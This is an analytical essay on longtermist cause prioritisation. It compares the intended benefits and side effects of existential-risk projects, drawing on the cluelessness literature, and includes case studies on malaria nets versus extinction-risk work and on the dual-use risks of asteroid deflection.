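But a project can have many roundabout effects and only one direct one. Two harmful four-step routes have a combined weight of 82%, slightly more than the direct benefit. Long routes are also more numerous than short ones, because every step can branch. We therefore can't infer a small total from a low probability for each route. The number of routes doesn't show that h is large, though, since many of them will be beneficial.

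The intended effect doesn't always take fewer steps than the side effects. Growth improves lives fairly directly, but work on existential risk often has to go through several steps before it does any good. A research group might have to make a discovery, persuade a government to act on it, and hope that other governments follow. If the discovery is itself dangerous, the harm requires only the first step, and Christiano's reasoning would then support a critic of the project.

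### Decisive events that may be close

Some longtermists answer doubts about prediction by pointing out that they don't have to predict very far ahead. If the world is going to settle into one of Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states within a few decades, the people planning a project need to predict only those decades. There is less time for something unexpected to interfere, so the intended effect is more likely to happen. Tarsney points out that the worse state, which the project is meant to prevent, must also be persistent, since otherwise the world would recover without help.

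The evidence about forecasting gives this some support. Expert accuracy falls towards chance after about five years, but Tarsney notes that it was still significantly above chance in the data behind this finding, collected by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. However, those experts were forecasting events. Estimating b or h requires forecasting the *difference* that one project makes to an event, which is harder. A forecaster can use polls to predict the winner of an election without knowing whether a particular leaflet gained or lost votes. On the scale of centuries, Tarsney finds it hard to name anyone who successfully predicted the future at all, let alone the effects of their own choices. One possible exception he gives is the founders of family fortunes, who may have some idea of what their investments will do for distant heirs.

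A nearby turning point also increases the influence of mistakes. If the next twenty years decide everything, an error this year could matter as much as a success. Both b and h should be easier to estimate when the turning point is near, but that alone is no reason to think b is larger.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the remaining uncertainty threatens their conclusion. They don't think any reasonable set of probability assignments includes even one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, quotes this claim and replies that it significantly understates how such work could backfire. Both sides agree that the turning point may be near, but they disagree about how well anyone can predict how a given project will affect it.

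### Crossing causal paths

The philosopher Simon Friederich gives the most developed general argument that such projects may backfire. His argument, in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025), begins by distinguishing sensitive causes from insensitive ones. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the surrounding conditions would have stopped it from having its effect. In Greaves's example, helping an old lady across the road leads to the birth of a particular child only because countless details of the day's traffic are as they are. An insensitive cause has its effect under many different conditions. Pressing a light switch, for example, turns on the lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room, as long as there is electricity and a working bulb.

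A person who wants to influence the world a hundred years from now must change something today and rely on a chain of intermediate causes to carry the change forward. For the plan to succeed by more than luck, each link has to be fairly insensitive to changes in circumstances.

According to Friederich, each link is also connected to other things that affect the outcome, often by equally insensitive paths. Unlike the accidental effects of helping the old lady, each of these paths is predictable enough to give us reason for concern or hope, but their combined effect is very hard to estimate. Greaves calls this kind of situation complex cluelessness, and Friederich argues that aiming at the long term from the start doesn't avoid it.

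He works through the example of research on solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. The intended path runs as follows:

1. Research improves our understanding of whether the technique is feasible.
2. Policymakers learn that it is an option.
3. They draw up plans.
4. Somebody releases aerosols, or fine particles, into the stratosphere.
5. The aerosols deflect sunlight.
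6. Temperatures are lower than they would otherwise have been.

A second path branches off from the chain at step 2. Once policymakers regard geoengineering as a real option, they may try less hard to cut emissions, so the research could increase warming on balance. A third branches off at step 4, because the aerosols would alter rainfall as well as temperature. The second path can do harm even if nobody releases any aerosols, whereas the benefit requires a release, so the harm faces fewer political obstacles.

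Evidence is also hard to collect. Geoengineering research has no record comparable to that of a charity that has distributed nets for years, and even a small trial could weaken the will to cut emissions. Friederich thinks that most efforts to reduce existential risk have this structure. For instance, reducing nuclear stockpiles might make war more likely, because a country less able to retaliate is a more attractive target for a first strike. Warheads are easy to count, so a disarmament campaign could appear to be succeeding while the risk of war rose. Even publicising a neglected danger might give ideas to someone who wants to cause harm.

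He accepts that there may be "no regrets" actions that avoid these problems, but finds it surprisingly hard to think of promising candidates. He also accepts that if existential risk is unusually high now, or if the values of our civilisation are about to become fixed, some attempts to reduce the risk may be excellent opportunities. He claims that aiming at the long term does not remove complex cluelessness.

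This is a reason to be unsure of the net shift, but not a reason to expect harm. Suppose that b is 1 and that the crossing paths are equally likely to add 5 to the risk or to take 5 away. The project then makes things worse half the time, but it still lowers the risk by 1 on average. (Someone who is clueless in Greaves's sense would not accept the even odds and would say that the average is unknown.) A critic who expects a loss needs some reason to think that the crossing paths do more harm than good on average. There is such a reason in the geoengineering example, because people might plausibly relax once a remedy appears to be available, but the general argument about crossing paths doesn't provide one for every project.

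### Reactions to safety measures

People often respond to protection by taking more risk. Suppose that a safety measure cuts the risk from each use of a dangerous technology by a fraction f, and that people respond by increasing their use of it by a fraction g. To a good approximation when the risks are small, the total risk changes by a factor of:

(1 − f)(1 + g)

The less a safety measure reduces the risk of each use, the less use has to grow to cancel the gain. Use has to grow by 25% to cancel a measure that makes each use 20% safer, and it has to double to cancel one that makes each use 50% safer.

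The reaction depends on how safe people believe the technology has become, which may be very different from how safe it is. Suppose that a measure cuts the risk per use by only 10%, but people think it halves the risk and so increase their use by 50%. The total risk is then 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times what it was, an increase of 35%. DiGiovanni raises a similar worry that work on AI safety might make AI companies complacent.

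Competition can make the problem worse. A state or company that risks everyone's survival keeps most of the gain if it wins but bears only a small part of the expected loss. It may therefore use any increase in safety to move faster, especially if it expects its rivals to do the same.

A full reversal still requires quite a strong reaction, and reactions can also favour safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) examine a world in which technology raises consumption but can create or reduce existential risk. Speeding up technology may raise the risk per period in the short run, but they find that it typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. One reason is that society spends less time at each level of technology. The other is that, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes more valuable,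 so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

The second reason assumes that society can make that sacrifice. Two rivals in a race may both want to slow down but be unable to, because whichever stops first loses its position. If the people who react to a safety measure can coordinate with one another, extra safety may well encourage them to seek more. If they can't, an offsetting increase in risk is more plausible, though its size should be measured for each technology rather than assumed.

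### Means that change more than the target

Anything powerful enough to noticeably change the chance of extinction probably works through something that much else depends on, such as a government, a market or a widely used technology. We would therefore expect large intended effects to come with large side effects. If a project does slightly more harm than good, making it ten times bigger might only make the net loss ten times as large.

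According to DiGiovanni, a plan succeeds only if it moves its target in the intended direction and its side effects are not bad enough to outweigh the benefit. Evidence that a plan meets the first requirement does little to show whether it meets the second. A study could prove that a surveillance programme catches people who are making biological weapons without showing whether the programme makes a lasting dictatorship more likely.

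Even people pursuing a goal that sounds harmless have to choose a particular method. Friederich gives the example of replacing fossil fuels with solar and wind power. A government could use subsidies or mandates, and could either name the technologies it favours or leave the choice open. Rules that favour solar and wind over nuclear power, or over fossil fuels with carbon capture, may be popular and cut emissions quickly. But they could also obstruct their own goal by making the last emissions very expensive to eliminate.

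A method can be powerful without being broad. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without requiring a new form of government. A designer can often choose the narrower of two methods, or add limits that reduce the side effects while keeping most of the benefit. Breadth may even be an advantage, if Christiano is right that good developments tend to help one another. For example, a health system strengthened to fight one disease may also cope better with another that nobody foresaw. A broad method will probably have large side effects, but we can't say whether they are bad without knowing something about the method.

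### Who looks for side effects

The people who know most about a project are often the people who proposed it. They have thought hard about how it could help and may have spent much less time on how it could do harm. Their list of effects can therefore make the project look better than it is, even if every effect on the list is real.

Suppose a project has ten good effects and ten bad ones, all the same size, so its net effect is zero. Its supporters find eight of the good effects and three of the bad, and report a net benefit of five. Opponents who find three of the good effects and eight of the bad would report a net harm of five. Anyone who knew that the supporters find 80% of the good effects and 30% of the bad could divide 8 by 0.8 and 3 by 0.3 to get the correct count of ten each. In practice nobody knows these percentages, because nobody has a complete list of the effects.

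DiGiovanni makes this problem central to his case. He argues that the possibilities people have considered are a sample from a much larger set, and that the sample is biased in ways nobody can accurately correct. A bias towards action may make reasons for a project easier to think of, and some kinds of risk aversion or selfishness may do the same for reasons against it. What occurs to people also depends on their interests, the conversations they happen to have, and who started the field they work in. He doesn't claim that these influences favour benefits overall, so his argument doesn't support a rule that h is usually larger than people think.

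His example is a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning computer systems that may be able to feel. If a supporter realises that public sympathy for such systems would make it easier for hostile ones to take power, they should think less of the campaign. It is much less clear whether the discovery should also make them more pessimistic about the effects still undiscovered, and by how much. DiGiovanni argues that people cannot simply assume unknown side effects average out to zero, because each new discovery is evidence about what else they have missed, and nobody can say how strong that evidence is.

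He concludes that we should assign a project a range of expected values, and call it better than the alternative only if it does better on every reasonable way of filling in the details. Since he thinks the range is wide, he recommends suspending judgment about which projects have better consequences overall. This standard is demanding, because one reasonable-looking set of assumptions on which a project does harm is enough to block a recommendation, even if the project does very well on all the others. A less drastic response would be to have critics search for side effects as hard as supporters search for benefits. The critics' list would be biased too, but in a different direction, and an effect that both groups found would be harder to dismiss.

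### When a high estimate is mostly error

A further bias can arise even when everyone is honest and considers every effect. Tarsney mentions in a footnote that the change in probability a project causes could be negative, but that an agent will only consider the project if she judges the change to be positive. So the projects under discussion have already passed a test based on somebody's estimate. Those with the highest estimates are most likely to receive money, and some of them rank that high because their estimates were too high.

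To see how large this effect can be, we can measure intended effects in units of a 10⁻⁸ reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the true intended effects of possible projects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. This distribution is the prior, which describes what we would expect of a project before anyone estimated its effect. Suppose also that estimates contain random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and that one project has an estimated benefit of 10 units.

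An estimate of 10 could come from an extraordinarily good project, from an extraordinarily lucky error, or from some of each. Because errors vary much more than true effects do, most of the 10 is probably error. The expected true benefit is the estimate multiplied by the share of the total variance that comes from true effects, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation:

10 × 1² / (1² + 3²) = 10 × 1/10 = 1

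Suppose the project also has a known side effect of 2. Someone who takes the estimate at face value calculates a net shift of 10 − 2, or +8. The correct expectation is 1 − 2, or −1. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, that person expects to save 800 million lives by funding a project with an expected loss of 100 million.

If people compare enough projects, we should expect some estimates as high as 10. Estimates in this example have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so the highest of a thousand will typically be a little over 10. A funder who always picks the best-looking proposal out of a thousand would regularly choose one with an estimate of about 10. Among all projects with positive estimates, about 40% would actually make the danger they target worse.

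This result assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, in which outstanding projects are rare. If a few real projects are vastly better than the rest, a high estimate is more likely to be genuine and should shrink less. The result also assumes that the average true effect is 0. If people are good at designing projects, as the argument from aiming suggests, the average will be higher, but it would have to be above about 1.1 for this project to be worth funding. Better measurement would also reduce the shrinkage: with an error of 2 instead of 3, the estimate would shrink to 2, which equals the side effect.

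It also matters that the side effect of 2 was *known*. If it were an estimate with the same prior and error as the benefit, it would shrink to 0.2, and the project would have an expected net benefit of 0.8. Correcting for selection error reduces the less reliable estimate more, and this applies to critics who collect alarming but speculative side effects as well as to enthusiasts who collect speculative benefits.

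### Questions to ask of a particular project

None of these arguments settles whether b is larger than h for projects in general, but they suggest what to find out about a particular project.

- How direct is the intended route? A route with few steps, whose results people can observe along the way, gives better reason to trust b. If the harm can happen earlier in the chain than the benefit, the number of steps favours h.
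- Will other people react? Users may take more risk and rivals may speed up, or both may become more careful. The answer depends on how safe they believe the measure has made them and on whether they can coordinate.
- Has anybody measured the side effect? A measured h deserves more weight than a guess, and a small measured h is a much better reason for confidence than a blank in the calculation. The measurement has to cover the whole effect on the risk, including changes outside the project's target.
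- Who made the estimates, and how did the project come to attention? An estimate from the project's own supporters, or from the winner of a large competition for funds, needs a larger correction than one from a person with no stake in the result. The same applies to a critic's estimate of the harm.

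## Case: malaria nets compared with work on extinction risk

Tomasik reports an unattributed claim that shaping the far future is 10³⁰ times more important than working on present-day problems. He traces it to a comparison between the number of people alive now and the number who might exist later. The ratio is 10³⁰ if there are about 10¹⁰ people today and 10⁴⁰ in the future. But donors pay only for a change in what happens, so the comparison should be between the changes that the same money makes.

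Suppose that $4 million of malaria nets saves 1,000 lives, as in the earlier example, and that a project against extinction with the same budget has an intended effect of 10⁻⁸ and a side effect of 0.8 × 10⁻⁸. Its net shift is 2 × 10⁻⁹. If V is 10⁴⁰, the project is worth 2 × 10³¹ lives, or 2 × 10²⁸ times as many as the nets save. This still multiplies only one of the two options by V. Let e be the amount by which the nets lower the total probability of catastrophe, with e negative if they raise it. The nets are then worth 1,000 + eV lives, and the ratio is:

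V(b − h) / (1,000 + eV)

If e is as small as 10⁻²⁰, the nets are worth about 10²⁰ lives and the ratio falls to 2 × 10¹¹. The original figure is roughly right only if the magnitude of e is far smaller than 10⁻³⁷.

### Why the nets' effect is unlikely to be zero

Tomasik argues that no serious charity has an expected effect on the far future that close to zero. He imagines studying a charity for years and listing every consideration in a spreadsheet. Any consideration that isn't perfectly balanced between good and bad moves the total away from zero, and the others would cancel it exactly only by coincidence. Even $5 million spent on a seemingly worthless charity moves labour and materials from one use to another, and he thinks it would be a miracle if all that activity had a smaller net effect on what we care about than $1 given to the best charity available.

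The spreadsheet argument is a good one against 10³⁰, but it shows only that e isn't zero, and e could still be tiny. An e of 10⁻²⁰ would be consistent with the argument and leave the extinction project two hundred billion times better. Tomasik believes the much stronger claim that most charities differ by at most tens or hundreds of times, which depends on how widely influence over the future is spread. Eight years later, he conceded that the differences could be somewhat larger if a small group had far more influence than everyone else, provided that donors could identify its members in advance and they weren't already very well known. He also stressed that his claim is about the size of effects, not their direction, and that he expects many charities to do net harm.

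One of his reasons for expecting smaller differences is that a charity has many effects, and a charity that is far ahead on one of them is rarely as far ahead on the rest. He gives an example with two charities, A and B, whose main effects per dollar are 1,000 and 1. Each also has three indirect effects:

A: 1,000 + 10 + 40 − 20 = 1,030

B: 1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1 = 7

The totals differ by a factor of about 147. The gap shrinks because B's indirect effects add up to six times its main effect, while A's barely change its total. If B's 6.5 were 0.5, B's total would be 1 and the ratio would be 1,030, slightly more than the ratio of the main effects. If B's −1 were instead −9, B's total would be −1, and B would do harm. Counting more effects can therefore widen a gap as well as narrow it. Tomasik accepts that the ratio becomes very large when one charity's total happens to be near zero.

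### Whether the effects add or multiply

*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*, a blog post replying to Tomasik, argues that he was wrong to add rather than multiply. It uses city growth as a model. If each city grows or shrinks by a random percentage every year, the percentages multiply, and after many years a few cities are enormous and most are small, even if none had a special advantage. Charities might work the same way, since good logistics or publicity increases the value of everything else a charity does.

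The post simulates charities with ten qualities each, scored at random between 0 and 10. When the scores are added, the totals cluster around 50, and about two-thirds should fall between 41 and 59. When the scores are multiplied, about two-thirds of the products should fall between roughly 20,000 and 10 million.

The post then writes a charity's impact as I = D × F, where D is its direct effect and F represents its indirect effects. It infers that the average of I is the average of D times the average of F, so charities whose direct effects differ by a factor of 1,000 also differ by a factor of 1,000 in total impact. Multiplying the averages is valid only if D and F are uncorrelated. It doesn't follow from the linearity of expectations, as the post claims, because linearity applies to sums. The conclusion also requires the two charities to have the same average F. If that average is negative,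 the charity with the larger direct effect does 1,000 times as much harm.

In the comments, Tomasik accepts that a charity's abilities multiply, because one organisation really can have twice the skill of another. He denies that its effects on the world do. Suppose that the goodness of the world is the level of peace, P, times the level of philosophical progress, Q. A charity that raises them by small amounts p and q changes the total by:

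(P + p)(Q + q) − PQ = pQ + qP + pq

If P and Q are both 1 and the charity raises each by a millionth, the first two terms total two millionths and the last is a millionth of a millionth. The effects add rather than multiply, because no charity can double the amount of peace in the world. The post's author answers that indirect effects may still grow in proportion to the direct one, since twice as many nets should produce twice as much extra schooling. Tomasik replies that health charities don't differ a thousandfold in how much they train staff, attract donors or get into the news.

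Both seem to be right, but about different effects. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) distinguishes knock-on effects, which the intended effect causes, from effects that the intervention causes in other ways. Extra schooling is a knock-on effect of preventing malaria, so it grows with the number of cases prevented. Staff training is an effect of the second kind, because it happens whether or not the nets work.

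Suppose one net charity does 1,000 units of direct good per dollar and another does 1. Each unit brings 3 more in knock-on effects, and every dollar given to either charity also does 5 units of good in other ways. The totals are 4,005 and 9 units per dollar, a ratio of 445. If those other effects are worth 500 units instead, the ratio is only about 9. One would therefore choose between the two models by comparing charities with very different delivery costs and checking whether their effects on staff, donors and publicity differ just as much.

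If the long-run effects of malaria nets are proportional to the lives they save, a large gap between two net charities remains when those effects are included. The same reasoning doesn't support a factor of 10³⁰ between nets and extinction work, because the two produce different things. Comparing them still requires an estimate of how much each life saved by nets changes the risk of catastrophe.

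### How nets could change the risk

Greaves discusses population more than any other route. The effect on extinction risk depends on whether nets make the population larger and whether a larger population is more dangerous. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, reviews the evidence on both. Nets help more children survive, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Many studies find that lower fertility offsets the effect of falling child mortality on population, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death prevented. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now will reduce population size. Mogensen finds it hard to draw firm conclusions because the studies use such different methods. A critic in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of his paper, thinks he overstates the uncertainty.

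A larger population could put more strain on natural resources and drive more species to extinction. It could also produce more inventions, and Mogensen cites historical evidence that larger populations have. Inventions might protect people from a catastrophe or cause one. Greaves says she doesn't know whether a larger population would make conflict more likely, or how it would change existential risk. She adds that a change in population could persist for thousands of generations. That would matter even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, because it would change how many people will live if humanity survives.

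Nets may also affect extinction risk through economic growth. Mogensen cites evidence that reducing malaria improves child development and speeds up economic growth, although some research contradicts this. In her lecture slides, Greaves lists changes in wealth, "and thereby extinction risk", among the unmeasured effects of nets. If Aschenbrenner and Trammell are right that faster technological progress typically lowers the chance of a catastrophe ever happening, the effect on growth may count in favour of nets. Tomasik is unsure whether growth is good for the far future, and worries that faster science could do more harm than good.

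The political argument mostly counts against nets. Greaves cites Emily Clough's concern that when outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments may provide less and citizens may stop demanding more. A state with a weaker health service might handle a dangerous pandemic badly, although that last step is speculative. Mogensen notes that net distributions typically involve local government agencies, which take responsibility for the logistics, so the concern may apply less to nets than to foreign-run clinics.

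Donors' later choices could matter more than any of these. Tomasik reasons that if 5% of the people drawn into one cause move on to another, recruiting for the first is about 5% as good as recruiting for the second. Greaves, for example, gave no more than £10 or £20 a month as a college tutor because she feared that aid didn't work. Then a student told her about GiveWell, which reviews the evidence on charities, and she became willing to give about a tenth of her salary. She now leans towards work on the far future.

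A gift to a net charity can also draw money away from work on extinction risk. Tomasik illustrates this kind of effect with a charity that sends homeopaths to poor countries, and the same arithmetic applies to nets. Suppose a net charity spends a tenth of its income on fundraising and each fundraising dollar brings in $10. A gift of $1,000 puts $100 into fundraising, which brings in another $1,000. If 5% of that would otherwise have gone to work on extinction risk, that work loses $50. Tomasik cautions that extra fundraising usually brings in less than $10 per dollar, so the loss would be smaller.

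According to Greaves, GiveWell's 2012 analysis of malaria nets counted little besides the deaths of young children, while the 2020 version added non-fatal illness, stillbirths and savings on treatment. It also deducted for lost immunity and for mosquitoes becoming resistant to insecticide. Greaves regards the changes as real progress but says they leave nearly all of the long-run effects uncounted.

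### The comparison without the stakes

When V is large, the ratio hardly depends on the thousand lives that the nets save now. V then cancels, as it does between any two projects, and leaves (b − h)/e.

The extinction project in the example has a net shift of 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is worth 20 million lives if V is 10¹⁶. Nobody has measured e, so the values in this table are only illustrations.

| e | Long-run value of the nets, V = 10¹⁶ | (b − h)/e | Better in the long run |
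|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 200,000 lives gained | 100 | The extinction project, by a factor of 100 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 million lives gained | 0.5 | The nets, by a factor of 2 |
| −2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 200,000 lives lost | −100 | The extinction project, because the nets do net harm |

If the project's side effect were 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ instead, its net shift would be −2 × 10⁻⁹. The ratio in the last row would then be +100, meaning the project would do a hundred times as much harm as the nets.

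We have fairly good reason to expect e to be small compared with b. A contributor to *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, another forum discussion, argues that if nets can predictably improve the long run just by happening to raise growth, people who set out to improve the long run should be able to do much better. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to prevent malaria were also the best way to secure the far future, just as it would be if the best way to support the arts were also the best way to improve human welfare. This makes the second row of the table unlikely if the project's net shift is close to its intended effect. But the argument compares e with b, while the ratio contains b − h, so a project with large side effects could have a net shift that is smaller than e or even negative.

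If nets affected the risk only through the flow of donors, and the sums at stake were as Tomasik supposes, e would be about plus or minus 5% of b − h, and the ratio would be about 20 or −20. The value of the nets would then also depend on whether extinction work does good. If that work made catastrophe more likely, nets that brought it new donors would add to the harm.

### Malaria nets and children's wishes

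Mogensen tests how far this uncertainty extends by comparing two charities that aren't trying to influence the far future. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes nets at about $4.50 each, and by GiveWell's 2018 figures, saving a young child's life costs a little under $4,500 on average. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to children with critical illnesses, at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013 it arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day fighting crime in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. A donation covered the city's costs of about $105,000. The same sum spent on nets would have saved about 23 children.

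Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good, impartially considered, need not prefer nets to granting wishes. He combines Greaves's sets of probability assignments with the maximality rule. Under this rule, which is like DiGiovanni's standard, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on *every* assignment in the set. With V at 10¹⁶, the preference for nets disappears if even one assignment implies that each life saved with them raises the risk of extinction by more than 10⁻¹⁶, compared with spending the money on wishes.

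Mogensen relies on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous for a rational person to exclude such an assignment from their set. He doesn't claim to have proved this. He also doesn't recommend Make-A-Wish, since the rule gives no reason to prefer it either. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

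The maximality rule is also open to dispute, as he acknowledges, because it can permit an option that isn't the best on any assignment. Suppose some assignments count against nets because nets increase the population. On those assignments, a family planning charity should do better than nets or wishes. If every assignment that favours wishes over nets has some such alternative, wishes would fail a stricter rule, which permits only options that are best on at least one assignment. Mogensen doubts that the alternatives are reliable enough for this, because they may have side effects of their own. A reader replying to Greaves suggests giving to nets and family planning together so that their effects on population offset each other, but admits having no similar remedy for the effects on the economy.

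Greaves says that cluelessness about nets tentatively pushes her towards work on extinction risk, because people who aim at the far future may find projects whose long-run benefits they can predict at least a little. Mogensen thinks there isn't good evidence that work on extinction risk achieves its ultimate aims, and expects that the maximality rule won't require anyone to prefer it.

An example in the table's units shows where they disagree. Suppose e lies between −2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on every assignment. If the project's net shift is always at least 10⁻⁹, the project is better on every assignment, however uncertain the sign of e is. If the net shift could be −10⁻⁹, the rule gives no preference. If malaria nets have only a weak effect on extinction risk, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether the people assessing the extinction project can rule out a harmful net shift.

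### Setting aside what we cannot assess

One response is to guess at everything, including the value of a larger population. Greaves is uncomfortable with this because the guesses would be arbitrary. A person who guessed that a larger population is good might spend a fifth of her salary on enlarging it, knowing that she could just as easily have guessed the opposite. If a friend guessed the opposite and donated accordingly, their donations would cancel out, and they would have done better to agree on a third cause.

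A more modest proposal is to base decisions on the effects we can estimate with reasonable care and ignore the rest. In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Chappell defends something close to this, because effects we know nothing about give us no reason to act either way. Lenman had called the reason to save a child a drop in the ocean beside the long-run stakes. Chappell replies that the strength of this reason depends on the value of the child's life, which is the same whatever else is at stake. He also thinks that how much to investigate depends on the budget. Someone who directs billions of dollars should probably look into overpopulation, while a person giving a few hundred can often ignore it.

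He also objects to using sets of probabilities. If we can't say that preventing malaria is better in the long run than doing nothing, we may have no more reason to support the Against Malaria Foundation than an imaginary For Malaria Foundation. Many people will conclude that something is wrong with the set, but that doesn't show which probability assignments to remove. A person could also refuse to spread malaria because it is wrong to kill people, whatever the long-run effects.

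Greaves finds the proposal to ignore effects we can't estimate tempting but mistaken. She compares it to looking only under a lamppost because we can't see into the darkness around it. The proposal causes a particular problem when one of the options is extinction work. Someone who thinks she can estimate the project's intended effect (b), but not its side effect (h) or the long-run effect of nets (e), will keep b and drop h and e. With V at 10¹⁶, she will compare a hundred million lives from the project with a thousand from the nets, again multiplying only one option by V. If she decides that she can't estimate b either, she will favor the nets by a thousand lives to none.

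DiGiovanni objects that the division between effects we can assess and effects we can't is arbitrary. Suppose saving a child is worth 1 and has two long-run effects. On our best evidence, the effect through population is between −5 and −3, and the effect through economic growth is between −1 and +9. If we consider them separately, we keep the population effect because we can tell it is bad, and drop the growth effect because we can't tell whether it is good or bad. The total is then between −4 and −2, and we shouldn't buy the net. If we treat the two as a single long-run effect, it lies between −6 and +6, so we drop all of it and buying the net is worth +1.

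A defender of the proposal could avoid this by counting only the effects that happen within, say, fifty years. Greaves gives an example against using a date alone. If you knew that pressing a red button today would set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years and kill millions of people, you would have an overwhelming moral reason not to press it. The boundary would have to depend on what we know, but in the example with the two long-run effects, we know the same things however we group them.

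## Case: technology to deflect asteroids

A spacecraft that can push one asteroid off a collision course with Earth could, in principle, push another onto one. Both the benefit and the side effect of work on deflection are therefore obvious. Astronomers also know far more about the danger from asteroids than anyone knows about the long-run effects of malaria nets. They can count asteroids and calculate how often they hit the Earth, which sets an upper limit on the risk that deflection could remove.

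### Sagan and Ostro's argument

The American space writer Dandridge Cole raised the worry in the early 1960s. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro brought it to wider attention in 1994 with two articles, *Dangers of asteroid deflection* in *Nature* and *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The second appeared shortly before a comet hit Jupiter, at a time when parts of the American defence establishment were promoting nuclear weapons as protection against asteroids.

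Sagan and Ostro put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across, which would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. They expect such an impact about once in 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. If it killed 1.5 billion people, that would average 3,000 deaths a year, compared with three million from smoking at the time. They accept that the end of civilisation might be a different kind of disaster from deaths by smoking, but argue that anyone who makes this distinction must compare asteroids with other threats to civilisation, including any that deflection creates.

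The leading proposal was to set off several nuclear explosions above an asteroid's surface, each of 20 megatons or less, and to track its orbit after each one. Sagan and Ostro argue that the same method could steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. This would be harder than deflecting one away, but not by orders of magnitude. They and their colleagues calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could divert the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. The largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons.

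In 1994, about 100 known asteroids were at least a kilometre across, and only about one of them a century would pass close enough for somebody to divert it into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought a full survey would find about 2,000 of that size. If the same proportion passed close enough, there would be one about every five years.

They conclude that the chance of misuse is "unknown but probably much higher" than the chance of a natural impact. Their evidence is that people like Hitler and Stalin sometimes come to power, and that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945. These examples show that a ruler might want to cause such destruction, but not how often one would also have the rockets, the time and enough obedient engineers, so we can't estimate h from them.

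### How likely a large impact is

Newer counts put the number of large asteroids well below 2,000. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimate that about 830 near-Earth objects are more than a kilometre across and about 20,000 are more than 140 metres across. For objects above 140 metres, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million orbits over 150 years and found three impacts. This implies about one impact every 11,000 years, though one more or one fewer hit would change the rate by a third. Two other recent estimates of the rate they cite are less than half as high.

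| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 metres | 11,000 to 25,000 years | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Over 1 kilometre | 570,000 to 660,000 years | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Over 5 kilometres | About 33 million years | About 1 in 330,000 |

These are long-run averages, and the risk for the coming century is lower because astronomers have found many of the objects and know they will miss Earth. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord reports that surveys have found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and probably all of the larger ones. If the missing 5% have similar orbits to the rest, as Nugent and colleagues think likely, the chance of an asteroid over a kilometre across hitting Earth this century falls from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 120,000.

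Most of those impacts would not be existential catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at one in a million. He says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds this range surprisingly narrow for the subject in general, but accepts that the evidence and models are better for asteroids than for most risks. Ord's figure is consistent with the 1 in 120,000 if roughly one in eight of those impacts would be an existential catastrophe, or fewer if comets account for part of his total.

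### The break-even point

Suppose the natural risk is 10⁻⁶ per century and deflection removes 90% of it. The intended effect is a risk reduction of 9 × 10⁻⁷. If misuse and accidents raise the chance of an existential catastrophe by more than this, the technology does more harm than good, whatever V is. With V at 10¹⁶, an added risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ leaves an expected gain of four billion lives, while an added risk of 10⁻⁶ produces an expected loss of one billion. If Ord's estimate of the natural risk is wrong by a factor of three, the break-even point could be as low as 3 × 10⁻⁷ or as high as 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Counting the 3,000 deaths a year in Sagan and Ostro's estimate would raise the break-even point by only about one part in 30,000.

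We can convert a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁷ into a chance of attack. Suppose that an asteroid deliberately steered into the Earth also has a one-in-eight chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The technology then adds as much existential risk as it removes if the chance of such an attack is about 1 in 140,000 per century. Few people would claim to know that the chance is lower.

The assumption that deflection removes 90% of the risk is also generous, because of comets. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. Those from the outer solar system arrive with only a few months' warning, and a defence against them was probably more than civilisation could afford. Surveys have since ruled out most of the danger from asteroids but not from comets. If comets were originally even 5% of the hazard, and surveys have ruled out 95% of the asteroid part, comets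 now make up about half of the remaining risk. A system that works only on asteroids could then remove at most half of that risk, and the break-even point would fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Whether anyone would use an asteroid as a weapon

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, argues in *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (2024) that Sagan overstated the danger. (SSSB stands for "small solar system body".) Most of Founders Pledge's arguments are reasons to lower h.

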